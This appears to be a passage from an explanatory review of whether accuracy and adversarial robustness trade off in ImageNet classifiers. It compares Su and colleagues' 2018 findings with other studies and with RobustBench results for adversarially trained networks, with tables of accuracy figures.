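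Although the three measures agree, they are not independent evidence, because they all use gradients of the same network, and gradient masking could make them all overstate its robustness. The attacks succeeded nearly every time, which rules out complete masking, and there is little reason to suspect partial masking in networks that were not trained to resist attacks. Still, a gradient-free attack would have been a better check than a third gradient-based measure. The transfer attacks don't use the target network's gradients, but their budgets were too large to test distances of 0.01 to 0.04.

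The evidence is stronger for NASNet's weakness than for AlexNet's strength. NASNet's small attack distances come from successful attacks, so its true minimum distortions can be no larger. AlexNet's larger distances are also upper bounds, and a better attack might have reduced them.

CLEVER helps here because its estimated lower bound for AlexNet can be compared with the CW attack's upper bound for NASNet. Converted back to undivided L2 distances, AlexNet's fitted CLEVER score is about 0.44 and NASNet's fitted CW distance is about 0.19. CLEVER would have to overstate AlexNet's robustness by a factor of 2.4 before the order could reverse. This is the best evidence in the data that the two networks really differ, but it assumes that both measures were divided by the same number. If the CW distances were in fact divided by three times the pixel count, NASNet's undivided distance would be about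 0.56 and the argument would fail.

### Other evidence on accuracy and robustness

Two years earlier, Rozsa and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016). They attacked eight ImageNet networks and found that larger changes were needed to fool the more accurate ones. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the eight were AlexNet, two VGG networks, two versions of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-v1) and three ResNets, so the selection overlaps a good deal with Su and colleagues'.

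The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Rozsa and colleagues used three methods that need little computation and tend to give loose upper bounds. If those bounds were looser for the deep ResNets than for AlexNet, the ResNets would look more robust than they are. Su and colleagues' iterative attacks are less likely to have this problem, which gives more reason to trust their result for the networks that both studies cover. The 2016 study also didn't restrict its comparison to a frontier, and its conclusion matches the slight gain from depth that Su and colleagues saw among ResNets.

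*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that there may be an inherent tension between robustness and accuracy. Su and colleagues cite it as proving that the trade-off exists in a simple setting.

Suppose one feature of the input matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and no small change can flip it. Another 1,000 features each equal 0.1 times the label plus independent random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages those 1,000 features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.2 toward the wrong label makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Whether photographs contain many weak features like these has to be tested empirically.

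Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is as unavoidable as the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, citing Su and colleagues' plots as part of their evidence. Their inequality relates the spread of a network's normalised loss over one pixel's values to the spread of its derivative. Neither quantity is the network's accuracy or its distance to an adversarial example, so the inequality does not directly imply a trade-off between them. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, a ResNet's ordinary accuracy rose from 98.65% to 99.57% during training while its accuracy under attack rose from 90.88% to 98.27%. They say the network had not yet reached the limit. But this makes the theory compatible with both outcomes, so plots showing a trade-off give it little support.

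#### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training has since produced ImageNet networks far more robust than ordinary ones of similar accuracy, so the frontier found in 2018 for 18 ordinary networks is not a limit for ImageNet networks in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks from the RobustBench leaderboard on 1,000 validation images, using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. A Swin-B network classified 79.1% of unaltered images correctly and 53.1% under attack. On Su and colleagues' BIM line, NASNet's average distance is 0.011 for random targets, which is within that budget, and untargeted attacks like those in the 2026 test need even smaller changes.

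Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy and robustness often improve together:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 version | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 version | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| XCiT, small | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT, medium | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT, large | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2020 version | 70.5% | 40.0% |
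| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2024 version | 69.6% | 42.4% |

The two Swin-B networks have the same number of parameters, and the later one is better on both measures. Larger XCiT networks also do better on both. Only the Wide ResNets show a small trade-off. With 1,000 images, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the 14-point gap between the Swin-B networks under attack is too large to be.

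These networks are still less accurate on unaltered images, on average, than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel collected 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench and looked up the accuracy of the same architectures with ordinary training. The robust networks averaged 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.12% on unaltered images, 8.52 points below their ordinary counterparts. The differences for individual networks ranged from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39. For architectures in the torchvision library, Bunzel used the weights from the original training recipes, not the improved later ones, so the gap to the best ordinary training may be larger.

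Matching architectures in this way avoids a weakness of Su and colleagues' comparison, in which any two models that differed in accuracy also differed in design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of 326 ImageNet models, also matches them, comparing training methods using only the architectures available for every method.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on the budget it trains against. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained four architectures on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes, at budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 3, a typical range for L2:

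| Network | Budget 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 66.5% |

The table shows accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 0.25, three of the four networks lost almost none of this accuracy, while their accuracy under attacks of that size rose by more than 20 points. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 45.9% to 73.6%. VGG-16 gained even more under attack, from 41.4% to 74.6%, but lost 2.5 points on unaltered images. At a budget of 3, the losses on unaltered images ranged from 7 points for DenseNet-161 to 16 for VGG-16.
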